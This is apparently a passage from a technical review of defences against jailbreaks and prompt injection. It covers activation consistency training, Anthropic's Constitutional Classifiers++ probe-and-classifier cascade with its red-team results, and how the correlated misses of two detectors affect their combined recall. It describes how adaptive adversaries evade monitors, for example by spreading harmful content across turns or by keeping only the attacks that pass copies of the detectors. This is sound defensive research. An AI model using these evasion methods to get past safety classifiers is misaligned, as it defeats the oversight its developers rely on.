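Shah and colleagues tested five reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They compared the method with training the model to reproduce its original reply to the plain request. The adaptive adversary was a language model trained separately against each protected model. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the unprotected models.

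Activation consistency training reduced the success rate of adaptive jailbreaks to nearly zero in three of the five models. Training on replies was less reliable. The results for prompt injections were weaker, and on GPT-OSS-20B the better method depended on whether the attack was adaptive. Fixed injections from one collection succeeded 29.6% of the time after activation consistency training and 4.4% after training on replies, while adaptive injections succeeded 37.0% and 57.4% of the time, respectively. Neither method was effective against adaptive injections on a small Gemma 4 model.

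The jailbreak training needed only about 100 pairs per model and 100 ordinary prompts, and it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by a few points. Shah and colleagues didn't test adversaries with direct access to the model's weights, models that people fine-tune further, or agents that read outside content while using tools.

Consistency training could also help a detector. If the training makes disguised requests produce nearly the same activations as plain ones, a probe trained on plain requests might recognise both. But it aligns the activations just before the reply, where Mishra and colleagues found that a detector's output mostly reflected the model's decision to refuse. A disguise that still stopped the model from refusing after the training would therefore probably evade the detector too. Shah and colleagues didn't test a detector, so this remains a guess.

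### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* combines several of these ideas in one system that protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's previous system used one classifier for prompts and another for replies, so attackers could spread harmful content across a conversation in parts that each looked innocent alone. The new classifiers therefore judge each reply together with the prompt. Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with another.

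The first stage is a linear probe on the activations of all layers. It has to score each token while the model is still writing, so that the system can stop a harmful reply. But each training label applies to a whole exchange. If every token of a harmful exchange counted equally, training would push up the probe's scores even on the harmless opening. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues solve this with two changes.

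They first average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that a single stray token can't dominate. (In use, an exponential moving average replaces the window.) They then weight the loss at each position t by

weight_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z/τ)

where z_t is the smoothed score, the sum runs over all positions, and τ is 1. Take an exchange with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3. The last position gets 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.06, compared with 2.7 if all positions counted equally, so the probe can keep its low scores on the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.0 instead of 1.0, so a confident false alarm costs much more. Both fit a system in which one alarm stops the reply.

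The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work they had not used for training. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. They counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point, and they say this may make the classifiers look somewhat better than they are.

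When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, and using fewer layers gave worse results. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. The probe did better than a very small text classifier and almost as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's stopped substantially more attacks than either alone. It also did better than averaging two text classifiers. The researchers chose the weights on the test set, which favours the combinations, but equal weights did nearly as well, so this probably didn't matter much for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The final system escalates an exchange to the text classifier when the probe's score passes a threshold, and then decides by

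final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

If the probe gives 1 and the text classifier −2, for example, the final score is −0.35. The text classifier can therefore outweigh a mildly suspicious probe score, but not always a very high one.

In the trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%. Human red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts, for rewards of up to $35,000. They had access to the protected model and eight target questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that answered more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of a model without safeguards. The red-teamers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack answered all eight questions in that much detail.

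| System | Cost of the safeguards | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
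| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the drop in compute, about 40-fold compared with the single exchange classifier. The refusal rate is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system in 2025, but slightly above the rates for the two text-only designs in the middle rows.

The evidence on robustness is weaker because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the final system had been as easy to break as the one in the first row, 198,000 queries would have revealed about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The four tests also used different monitored models, and the last two replaced four of the eight questions. The final system may be the most robust, but the table doesn't establish this.

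Nobody in the reward programme found an attack that got past the cascade of two text classifiers and drew fully detailed answers to every question. Experts outside the programme later found one, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final system might therefore have similar undiscovered weaknesses, even if no known attack on it has fully succeeded. The researchers also found that ordinary software bugs could let attacks through however good the classifiers were, so testers should attack the whole deployed system and not only its detectors.

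### When two detectors miss the same attacks

Adding a second detector helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. In the adaptive test by Wen and colleagues, the targeted probe ended with a recall of 0.475 and the untargeted text classifier with 0.600, each at a 5% false positive rate. If either may raise the alarm, an attack gets through only when both miss it. If the misses are independent,

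recall = 1 − (0.525 × 0.400) = 0.79

If the probe also misses everything that the text classifier misses, the combined recall is just 0.60, and the probe adds nothing. Between these cases, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0.3 gives a combined recall of about 0.72.

False alarms combine in the same way. The table compares a system that raises an alarm if either detector triggers with one that requires both to trigger.

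| | Recall, either | False positive rate, either | Recall, both | False positive rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 79% | 9.75% | 28.5% | 0.25% |
| Errors that overlap fully | 60% | 5% | 47.5% | 5% |

If either detector can raise the alarm and the two never flag the same harmless text, the combined false positive rate would reach 10%. Comparing the combination's 79% recall with the text classifier's 60% is therefore unfair, because the combination may raise nearly twice as many false alarms. To bring the total back to about 5%, the developer would have to set each detector's false positive rate to about 2.5%, which would lower the recall of both.

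Some evidence suggests that probes and text classifiers make different errors. On Anthropic's red-team exchanges, the probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers did. But those exchanges came from a fixed collection. The probe was also trained on the same data as the text classifiers, with labels from another text classifier, so a mistake in the labels could affect all of them.

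Even if the detectors' errors are independent on a fixed collection, an adversary can make them coincide by choosing what to send. If an adversary writes 1,000 attacks and the two detectors miss them independently at the rates above, about 210 will get past both. An adversary who can test the attacks on copies of the detectors can send only those 210, which reduces the combined recall to zero. The 0.600 is also probably too optimistic for this adversary, since Wen and colleagues aimed their attacks only at the probe.

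The watermarking experiments include a small test of such selection. Aremu and colleagues checked 1,000 candidate attacks against four watermark detectors with different keys. Sixteen (1.6%) got past all four, close to the 1.9% expected if each detector independently missed 37%. A fifth detector, whose key wasn't used in the selection, missed only 6 of those 16. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 61%, but the result fits the idea that an adversary who selects attacks that evade the detectors they can check gains little advantage against one they can't.

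A tester should let the adversary attack the whole combination, with the access a real adversary would have to each part, and record every detector's decision on each successful attack. The tester can then calculate the combined recall by counting the attacks that all detectors missed, without assuming that the detectors miss attacks independently.
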